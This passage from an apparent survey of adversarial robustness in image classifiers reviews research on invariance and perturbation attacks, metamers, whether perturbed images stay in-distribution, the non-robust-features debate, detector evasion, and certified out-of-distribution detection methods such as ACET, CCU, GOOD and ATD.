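Cross-entropy loss rewards logits that predict the label, and Jacobsen and colleagues argue that it gives the network no reason to use every feature that matters. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If y is the label, the information in an image x splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; logits) + I(y; ignored numbers | logits)

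The last term is the information about the class that the ignored numbers add to what the logits already provide. Training with cross-entropy increases the information in the logits. Once the logits determine the label of every training image, the last term is zero and further training cannot make the logits more informative about those labels. The ignored numbers can still contain plenty of information about the class. This information is redundant on the training data, but it matters if an attacker changes an image so that the logits and the ignored numbers indicate different classes.

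Their MNIST network fits this account. Its logits gave a test error of 0.39%, and a classifier trained only on the ignored numbers had a slightly lower error of 0.34%. They then added a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make this classifier fail. The error from the ignored numbers rose to 27.7%, while the error from the logits stayed at 0.38%. After this training, swapping the ignored numbers changed a digit's style but not its identity.

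A harder test added a shortcut to the training data. Each MNIST image had one extra pixel on its left border, and the pixel's position indicated the class. Without that pixel in the test images, an ordinary ResNet misclassified 73.8% of the digits. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% after standard training and 34.7% with the new loss. The choice of loss clearly matters, but an error rate above one third is still high for such simple images.

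### Images that only the network recognises

Feather and colleagues' evidence from people suggests that cross-entropy on labels cannot be the only cause. They altered noise to match a photograph's activations and called the result a metamer, the usual term for a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response in some system.

The photographs came from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock, with 25 in each. A participant saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. On average, people recognised nearly 90% or more of the natural photographs. On metamers from the last layers, they did little better than guessing, and their wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently seeing some other object in the images.

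Four networks trained without labels produced equally unrecognisable metamers. These networks learn to give similar features to different crops and colourings of the same picture. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help. Late-layer metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words were also unrecognisable and sounded like noise.

Other networks also mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. This supports the word "excessive" in the 2018 paper's title, because other good classifiers would presumably share these invariances if recognising objects required them.

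The study also tested whether networks that are more robust to perturbations have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the others. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one far more easily. A network can therefore improve on one kind of error without improving as much on the other, as the view predicts.

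### Changed labels inside the allowed radius

Metamers can differ from the original photograph by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for invariance errors within the radius a defence is supposed to cover.

Their attack does not use the network. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, it searches the training digits of other classes for one that nearly coincides with the test digit after small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then moves the test digit as far towards this neighbour as the L∞ radius allows. Another version limits how many pixels change and keeps only the groups of pixels that seem to matter, such as the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8.

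Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on the same new label. The researchers then checked how often two networks agreed with people on the successful images:

| Limit on the change | Digits with a new label | Undefended network agrees | PGD-trained network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
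| L∞ radius of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞ radius of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The PGD-trained network was trained with an L∞ radius of 0.3, so only the middle row tests it within that limit. That row covers 21 images, and the undefended network agreed with people on 7 of them. The samples are small, but the undefended network did better in every row.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. People agreed on a new label for 26% of these at a radius of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. As the discussion of clipping explained, edits within a radius of 0.3 leave a digit's strokes brighter than its background, but evidently that does not always preserve the label.

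The hand-made digits had their most striking effect on a network that was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched the original ones on 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but they matched people's labels on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, many of which no longer fit the changed digits.

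### The trade-off

These failures follow from the choice of radius. For each image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. If the radius is below ε*, robust training never uses a wrong label for that image, though the network may remain too sensitive to larger changes that leave the true label the same. A radius above ε* can train the network to keep the original label on images whose true label has changed.

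No single radius avoids both problems, because some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird visible. A better measure of distance would help, but they proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. With a measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labeled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly.

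The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues note that no perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly robust but useless. In a less obvious case they describe, the classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This makes it very robust on MNIST, where most pixels are already nearly black or nearly white. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.49 that make a 1 look like a 4, and the resulting black-and-white image will be exactly the same as before.

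Their second version of the spheres task shows why a test for one error can miss the other. The points have 500 coordinates and lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, but the classifier measures distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. It is still nearly perfect on ordinary test points. An invariance attack can start on the inner sphere and increase the ten unused coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, typically a change of about 0.7, and the classifier will still label it "inner". A perturbation attack can start on the outer sphere, shrink the used coordinates and increase the unused ones, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but is labelled "inner". Perturbation attacks that stay on a sphere fail from the inner one, and invariance attacks fail from the outer one, so an evaluator who used only one kind of attack would wrongly conclude that half of the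 points were safe.

A network can learn too much robustness and still score well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are hard to disturb and happen to predict the label in the dataset. For the classifier on the plane that uses x₂, if x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5 and x₂ is always 1 or −1, any change of up to 0.99 does not change the classifier's answer, but a change slightly above 0.5 to x₁ can reverse the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is one such feature, since it is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset but would be a poor definition of one.

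They also trained networks against PGD with L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's. Even a network trained with a radius of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. That network was not robust to PGD at 0.3, where its accuracy was 6%. Adding random rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem, but networks trained with large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

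All of these measurements come from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only vision dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations. They expect the trade-off to appear on other datasets as robustness improves, and point to CIFAR-10 defences that aimed for a radius of 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. A perturbation of 32/255 can turn an image of one class into an image of another. There is much less evidence of harm at 8/255.

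The trade-off also concerns labels and does not necessarily extend to features. Engstrom's group found that adversarial training made it harder to give one image the features of another, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as the opposite effect. A network's labels can become more rigid while its features become better at separating different images.

### Where a chest X-ray fits

In one example from Liang and colleagues, an altered chest X-ray had nearly the same ResNet-18 features as a photograph of Santa Claus. Compared with the photograph, the X-ray looks like a clear case of excessive invariance, because the features barely differ even though the content is completely different. Liang and colleagues explain the match by the encoder's reduction in the number of dimensions, which also concerns information the network discards.

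The definitions do not quite cover this case. The oracle in the 2018 paper must pick one of the classifier's classes, and an X-ray belongs to none of them. Tramèr and colleagues let their oracle place an input in a "garbage class", but their definition of an invariance-based example excludes such inputs. This makes sense for digits, since an attacker could otherwise succeed by scribbling over a 3 until it was no longer a digit. But it also rules out the altered X-ray and most of the metamers that people could not recognise.

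The obvious repair is to allow "none of these" as a correct answer. The system needs that answer too, because a plain ImageNet classifier is wrong about every X-ray before anyone attacks it. Suppose that the classifier has an OOD detector that rejects the original X-ray:

| Input | Correct answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Its class | Its class |
| Original X-ray | None of these | None of these |
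| Altered X-ray | None of these | The photograph's class |

As on the plane, comparing the altered X-ray with the photograph shows that the system is too invariant, while comparing it with the original X-ray shows that the system is too sensitive, because a faint change made the system accept an image that it should reject.

For the medical scans, the size of the change favours the second description, because clipping keeps the altered X-ray very close to the original, while the photograph is much further away. The feature-matching attack therefore does not expose only an invariance error, even with the extra answer. It needs an encoder that gives different images the same features and whose features change a lot when the X-ray barely changes.

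As the radius grows, a large change in the features becomes weaker evidence that the network is too sensitive. Feather and colleagues set no limit on the radius, so their images can end up far from the starting noise, and such a change is then no sign of excessive sensitivity. The remaining fault is that the network fails to distinguish those images from photographs.

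## Whether a perturbed image is still in the distribution

Liang and colleagues' contrast between their attack and PGD assumes that PGD's output stays in the distribution. They count a slightly altered photograph of a panda as in-distribution, unlike an altered X-ray. But "in the distribution" can mean at least three things:

- **Human test:** people still see an object of the same class.
- **Pixel test:** the pixel values are probable under the source of the training data.
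- **Feature test:** the feature vector looks like those of real images.

An input can pass one test and fail another. The altered X-ray fails the human test because nobody would mistake it for an everyday object, but its features match those of a photograph. A photograph with faint random noise passes the human test, but a good statistical model of the pixels can detect the noise.

Labelling experiments like those described earlier can determine whether a perturbed image passes the human test. It usually does when the radius is small enough.

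### How probable the pixels are

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) proposed that perturbed images fool classifiers because they are improbable under the training distribution. A network is trained on few such images, so it does badly on them, much as a network trained on MNIST digits does badly on photographs of house numbers.

One test of whether a perturbed image is still in the distribution uses PixelCNN, a generative model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. PixelCNN works through an image row by row, calculating the probability of each colour value from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of all 3,072 probabilities, so the effects of faint changes compound. If a perturbation made each value just 1% less probable, the whole image would become about 26 trillion times less probable.

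They then compared each new image with the training images:

p = (number of training images that are no more probable than the new one + 1) / (number of training images + 1)

With 50,000 training images, a new image that is more probable than only 499 of them gets a p-value of 0.01. If new images come from the same source as the training images, their p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly. Those of images from four attacks with a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale, including the basic iterative method, clearly were not, because the attacked images tended to be less probable.

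However, random noise with the same radius also made images improbable, yet it lowered a normally trained ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while the basic iterative method lowered it to 0%. Low probability alone therefore does not explain why attacks work. Song and colleagues suggest that many networks share a bias that makes them vulnerable to some improbable images and not others.

The PixelDefend defence tries to move an image back into the distribution before classifying it. It goes through the colour values in order and changes each one to the most probable value within 16 of the original. This raised the ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tested at a radius of 8. Athalye and colleagues lowered that figure to 9% with an attack that took the cleaning step into account. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no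 more robust. Making an image more probable is evidently not enough to protect the classifier, although the cleaned images were still less probable than real ones.

### Leaving the manifold

A manifold is a set of points that can each be identified with fewer numbers than the surrounding space has dimensions. The Earth's surface, for example, lies in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude identify any place on it. Images may have a similar structure. A picture of a printed letter might have 784 pixels, but the letter, its font and a few numbers for its position, size, slant and rotation could determine every pixel.

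In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made a dataset whose pictures lie exactly on a known manifold. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, slanted, resized and rotated them at random. After attacking a picture with PGD, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the position, size, slant and rotation that best reproduced the attacked picture. The L2 distance between this reproduction and the attacked picture measured how far the attack had moved the picture from the manifold.

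Handwritten characters have no such recipe, so the manifold around each image was approximated by a flat surface through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

For the printed letters, the point on the manifold closest to the perturbed image was almost always the original image. The perturbed image's distance from the manifold was therefore about the same as the size of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. Results were similar for the handwritten characters.

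Random noise would also move an image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. In a 784-dimensional space, only about 50/784, or 6%, of the noise's squared length lies along a given 50-dimensional surface, so the noisy image would end up at a distance from the manifold of about 97% of the noise's length. The measurement shows that PGD images leave the manifold, but not that leaving it causes the network to misclassify them.

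Comparing PGD with attacks that stay on the manifold gives better evidence. Stutz and colleagues made such attacks by changing the settings that generate a picture instead of its pixels. Where the true settings were unknown, they used a generative model. These attacks were harder to find and made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. With more training data, networks made fewer ordinary mistakes and resisted these attacks better, but more data did little to protect networks without adversarial training against ordinary PGD. This suggests the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses.

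Simple datasets can exaggerate how clearly perturbed images leave the distribution. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a detector that appeared to separate attacked MNIST digits from clean ones. It worked because the border pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always black, and typical attacks brighten them slightly. They found no such difference between attacked and clean images on CIFAR-10.

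The printed letters settle the pixel test for one artificial source, but nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. A source of realistic images with known probabilities would settle whether perturbed images from that source are still in its distribution. Without one, the best available evidence would be a small perturbation that fools a classifier but keeps the image as probable as a typical test image under several good generative models. That would show that small perturbations do not have to take an image out of the distribution.

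### Learning from perturbed images with wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations contain real information about the distribution. In their account, ordinary images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse.

For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative with allowed perturbations. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the average can fall to −0.3.

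Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to classify real images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.
3. Perturb each image slightly so that the classifier gives it the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels.
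6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, and under the fixed rule its visible content is misleading. A network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would misclassify clean photographs of dogs, and could score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The actual results were much better. The table also includes Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

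| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also used feature matching to make training images. They started from a randomly chosen image, changed it until its features matched those of another image, and gave it the other image's label. With a normally trained encoder, the results tended to look like the starting image. A network trained on them was still fairly accurate on clean test images but had almost no robustness. When the encoder was adversarially trained, networks trained on the resulting images had some robustness without any adversarial training of their own.

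These experiments do not show that a perturbed image as a whole is in the distribution. A picture of a dog with faint patterns typical of cats may combine features that are each found in real photographs but rarely together. The image could then be improbable, as its low likelihood under PixelCNN suggests, even though its perturbation contains real information about cats.

### Replies to the experiment

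*Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations had also added faint traces of robust features, which a small change cannot reverse. He trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so such traces could explain a fair part of the original 63.3%. With fixed targets, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-target result is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

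*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify images correctly from mislabelled ones even without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another test, he used an MNIST classifier to label pictures of clothing as digits. A network trained only on those pictures recognised 91.04% of real MNIST digits. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, which is a form of distillation.

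*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented the most direct challenge. Nakkiran changed the PGD step to push one network towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct class. With an L∞ radius of 8/255, the attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time. But a newly trained network gave the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% under ordinary PGD.

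He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets:

| Perturbation | New network gives the correct class | New network gives the class assigned by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's version | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels. Small perturbations can therefore fool a network without containing anything that helps classify real images. Even with ordinary PGD, the visible objects had more influence than the perturbations in this test. With an L2 radius of 2.5, ordinary PGD gave 33.2% for the correct class and 27.3% for the assigned one.

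Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features, in which images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when he gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a ResNet until it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

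Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace's explanation. In both experiments, the training labels agree with the original network's predictions, so if that agreement were enough, training on Nakkiran's images should also have taught the new network to classify clean images. This is a good reply, and a narrower claim still holds: ordinary PGD perturbations often contain information about real images, but adversarial perturbations in general do not have to.

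### Features that overlap

More recently, researchers have studied how a network's internal structure lets a perturbation affect its answer. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others.

Suppose the direction a network uses for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each feature by 0.1 raises the cat signal by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything typical of cats. The perturbation would look like noise because it mixes many unrelated patterns.

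*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments using toy models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable. It also proposes that correlations in the training data determine how features overlap. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar overlaps, which could explain why one perturbation often fools several of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had suggested that small patterns without obvious meaning become entangled with larger ones that people can recognise.

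If the superposition account is right, an image can acquire features typical of cats without containing any pattern found in photographs of cats, so we could infer little about its pixels from its passing the feature test. But superposition alone does not easily explain the relabelling experiment. If a new network learned to associate 100 unrelated patterns with the label "cat", there is no obvious reason why it would recognise clean photographs of cats. Non-robust features and superposition may both contribute, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* presents its account as an addition to earlier explanations.

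### Whether a detector can tell

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argued that adversarial examples, by definition, differ statistically from legitimate data. It proposed a statistical test for groups of images and an extra output class that a network could use to flag individual perturbed images.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including these two, and found ways around all of them. The extra output class caught 98.5% of attacked MNIST digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The group test could not distinguish 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

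Another of the ten detectors applied a version of the feature test, measuring how close an image's features were to those of training images in the class the network had chosen. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time, although the attack was designed only to change the predicted label.

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary PGD images have unusual features. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, a statistical test that compares groups of feature vectors detected them every time from sets of 30 images. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding, because they used their own smallest-change attack instead of PGD, and their group test compared images instead of features. Features can also be close to the training data individually and still have an unusual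 spread as a group.

Kaya and colleagues then designed an attack to remove the difference. It uses PGD to minimise

γ · (statistical distance between the features of attacked and natural images) + (cross-entropy loss for the target classes)

The constant γ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The attack perturbs 250 images together, so that their features have the same distribution as those of natural images. The L∞ radius was 0.03, or about 8/255.

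When the attack matched only the last features before the logits, detectors on most earlier layers still caught it at least 80% of the time with sets of 100 images. When it matched every layer, 97% of the images received their target class, and the detection rate at each layer was between 0% and 3%. The tests would flag about 5% of natural sets by mistake, so they were not useful for detecting this attack. Raising γ, the weight on avoiding detection, from 32 to 128 made the images even harder to detect but reduced the success rate from 97% to 58%.

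Ordinary PGD images can therefore fail the feature test, but an attacker can make perturbed images pass it on every layer, at least in sets of this size. Larger sets are harder to disguise, and Kaya and colleagues found that detectors needed more than 1,000 attacked images to perform acceptably. A detector would show that perturbed images must have unusual features only if it kept catching them, preferably from single images, when attackers knew how it worked.

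### Why a reliable detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that such a detector would also solve much of the problem of robust classification. Suppose that a system labels a clean image correctly and, for every perturbation within a radius ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. A defender could then build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists perturbations of up to ε/2:

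1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

For example, a single pixel has a clean value of 0.50, and the radius is 0.10. An attacker changes the pixel to 0.55, the system rejects it, and the defender searches from 0.50 to 0.60. The search is sure to find an accepted value because the range includes the clean value. Every value in the range is also within 0.10 of the clean one, so any label the system gives there must be correct.

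For real images, the search would take far too much computation to be practical. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into an equally impractical detector for ε.

The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's reported performance is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

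The theorem applies to any detector, whether the detector examines pixels or features, but it concerns the worst perturbation within the radius. It does not rule out a detector that catches ordinary PGD images, which are optimized only to cause a wrong label.

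## Whether a defence against one attack protects against the other

A defence against perturbation attacks should keep a classifier's label the same, while a defence against OOD attacks should keep the system rejecting unfamiliar inputs, or at least reporting low confidence. Sehwag and colleagues' results for adversarial training suggest that the two kinds of attack are not a single problem. On MNIST, this defence stopped nearly all attacks that started from digits but almost none that started from other images.

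### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that extreme confidence about some unfamiliar inputs is almost unavoidable for networks built from ReLU units. A network with one input x and two classes shows the idea:

logit A = ReLU(x)
logit B = 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

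Between 0 and 1, only logit A rises. Above 1, logit B rises three times as fast as A, and B minus A is 3(x − 1) − x = 2x − 3. The probability of B is therefore 0.73 at x = 2, 0.993 at x = 4 and 0.99999996 at x = 10. If every training input lay between 0 and 2, the data would not justify near-certainty at x = 10.

The general proof works the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. Multiplying an input by larger and larger constants moves it along a straight line, which must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others therefore grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

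The exception is when the logits tie, as in the example, where both stay at zero when x is negative and the probability stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues think such ties are very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant, as in ODIN, does not help because the lead still grows without limit.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, but the same method works on them. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing constant until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the results to the valid pixel range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

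### Training for low confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues' remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds a second term to the usual loss:

cross-entropy on the training images + average over noise images of [ max over δ of log(highest class probability) ]

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. PGD finds the perturbation of each noise image that makes the network most confident, and training then lowers that confidence. Half of each training batch was noise, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixel values at random, and then blurring the result. The perturbations were limited to an L∞ radius of 0.3.

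The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one also trained on noise that was not adversarially perturbed, and one trained with ACET.

| Test input | Normal | Plain noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
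| Noise after PGD | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 images after PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise lowered the network's confidence on noise, but PGD restored it almost completely. Training with ACET prevented this and gave a slightly lower error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images than normal training. Neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other classes.

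The last row is some evidence of transfer, because the ACET network had never trained on perturbed photographs. Hein and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected. The benefit was uneven. When they used confidence to separate PGD images from clean ones, ACET raised the AUROC from 0.004 to 0.778 on house numbers, but only from 0.034 to 0.512 on CIFAR-10, which is about the same as guessing. Lower confidence also doesn't correct a wrong label.

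### A density model of the pixels

ACET comes with no guarantee. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained one by changing the model itself. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines a classifier with two estimates of how probable an input's pixels are. One estimate, p_in, describes the training images, and the other, p_out, describes a broad collection of other pictures. With M classes, the final probability of a class is

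(network's probability · p_in(x) + (1/M) · p_out(x)) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

CCU gives nearly the same output as the network where p_in is much larger than p_out, and gives every class a probability close to 1/M where p_out is much larger.

Both estimates are Gaussian mixtures, each a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves around chosen centres. Meinke and Hein forced the curves in p_out to be wider than those in p_in, so that p_out dominates far from the data.

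For example, suppose the input is a single number, there are ten classes, and each mixture has one curve centred at zero, with width 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out. At a distance r from the centre, p_in/p_out = 2 · e^(−3r²/8). Even if the network is always 100% confident, CCU's confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. The theorem about ReLU networks still holds for the network inside CCU, but far from the data that network's confidence has almost no effect on CCU's confidence.

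The same formula also gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a region. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest region in which CCU's confidence on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 11%. They then ran PGD inside these regions against CCU and other detectors, with 500 steps and 50 restarts. The table shows how well each detector separated the noise from CIFAR-10 images:

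| Detector | AUROC, plain noise | AUROC, attacked noise |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| ACET | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CCU's perfect score was certain in advance, because Meinke and Hein chose the regions using its guarantee. The useful result is that most of the other detectors did badly. None of the regions contained a training or test image, so nothing justified accepting inputs from them.

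CCU is also the detector that Liang and colleagues could not break with feature matching, although they give no figures for the attempt. If an X-ray is altered to match a photograph's features, the network gives it the photograph's class probabilities, but p_in and p_out depend on the X-ray's pixels, which are still unlike a photograph's. Liang and colleagues attribute this resistance to the mixtures not reducing dimensionality, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Glow does not reduce it either and their attack fooled Glow. A Gaussian mixture's density has to fall as the pixels move away from its centres, whereas Meinke and Hein point out that nobody can directly control what models like Glow do far from the data. Liang and colleagues warn that Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit to high-dimensional data such as medical images.

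CCU does not protect against the basic PGD attack on labels. For each input, it multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the ranking of the classes does not change. A perturbation that makes the network classify a panda as a gibbon makes CCU do the same, though perhaps with less confidence. A defence can therefore withstand feature matching while leaving a classifier as vulnerable to perturbation attacks as it was before.

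### Proven limits around other OOD inputs

CCU's test used random noise, which is very far from any photograph. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced GOOD, a training method that gives guarantees around more realistic OOD images. It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values at each layer from the range each pixel can take within an L∞ radius.

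Suppose a classifier's three logits stay between −0.1 and 0.2 for every allowed change to an OOD image. The confidence is highest when one logit is 0.2 and the others are −0.1, which gives e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 2e^(−0.1)), or about 40%. No attack within the radius can raise the confidence above that limit. GOOD calculates such a limit for each OOD training image and adjusts the weights to lower it.

The guarantees carried over to OOD datasets that were not used in GOOD's training. A digit classifier trained with GOOD separated handwritten letters from digits better than any other method at the time, although its training data contained no letters. GOOD hardly reduced accuracy, even on CIFAR-10. By contrast, the certified CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, whose labels provably resist perturbations, classified fewer than half of clean images correctly.

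One likely reason for the difference is that low confidence is easier to guarantee than a correct label. Around an OOD image, the network only has to keep its logits nearly equal, whereas a robust classifier has to keep the correct logit largest around every photograph. GOOD's guarantee does not cover the labels of perturbed photographs.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduces ProoD, which combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that decides only whether an input is in-distribution. The combination limits confidence around OOD images and stops it from rising as inputs move far from the training data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

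### Training on attacked outliers

The most direct way to seek protection against both attacks is to train against both. ALOE, the method from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, minimises

cross-entropy on attacked training images + λ · (cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the network's output on attacked outliers)

The outliers are real images from outside the training classes. During training, PGD computes new perturbations for both the outliers and the training images. ATOM, from the same group, perturbs only the outliers.

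Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods had been too weak. Some had used a radius of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and others had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. The team ran PGD on the detector's score with a radius of 8/255, raising the scores of OOD images, lowering those of CIFAR-10 images, or both.

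The table gives the AUROC, averaged over eight OOD datasets. If a network was tested with several scoring rules, the table shows the result for the one that did best when both kinds of image were attacked.

| Method | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| Adversarial training | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |
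| HAT, a more accurate variant | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

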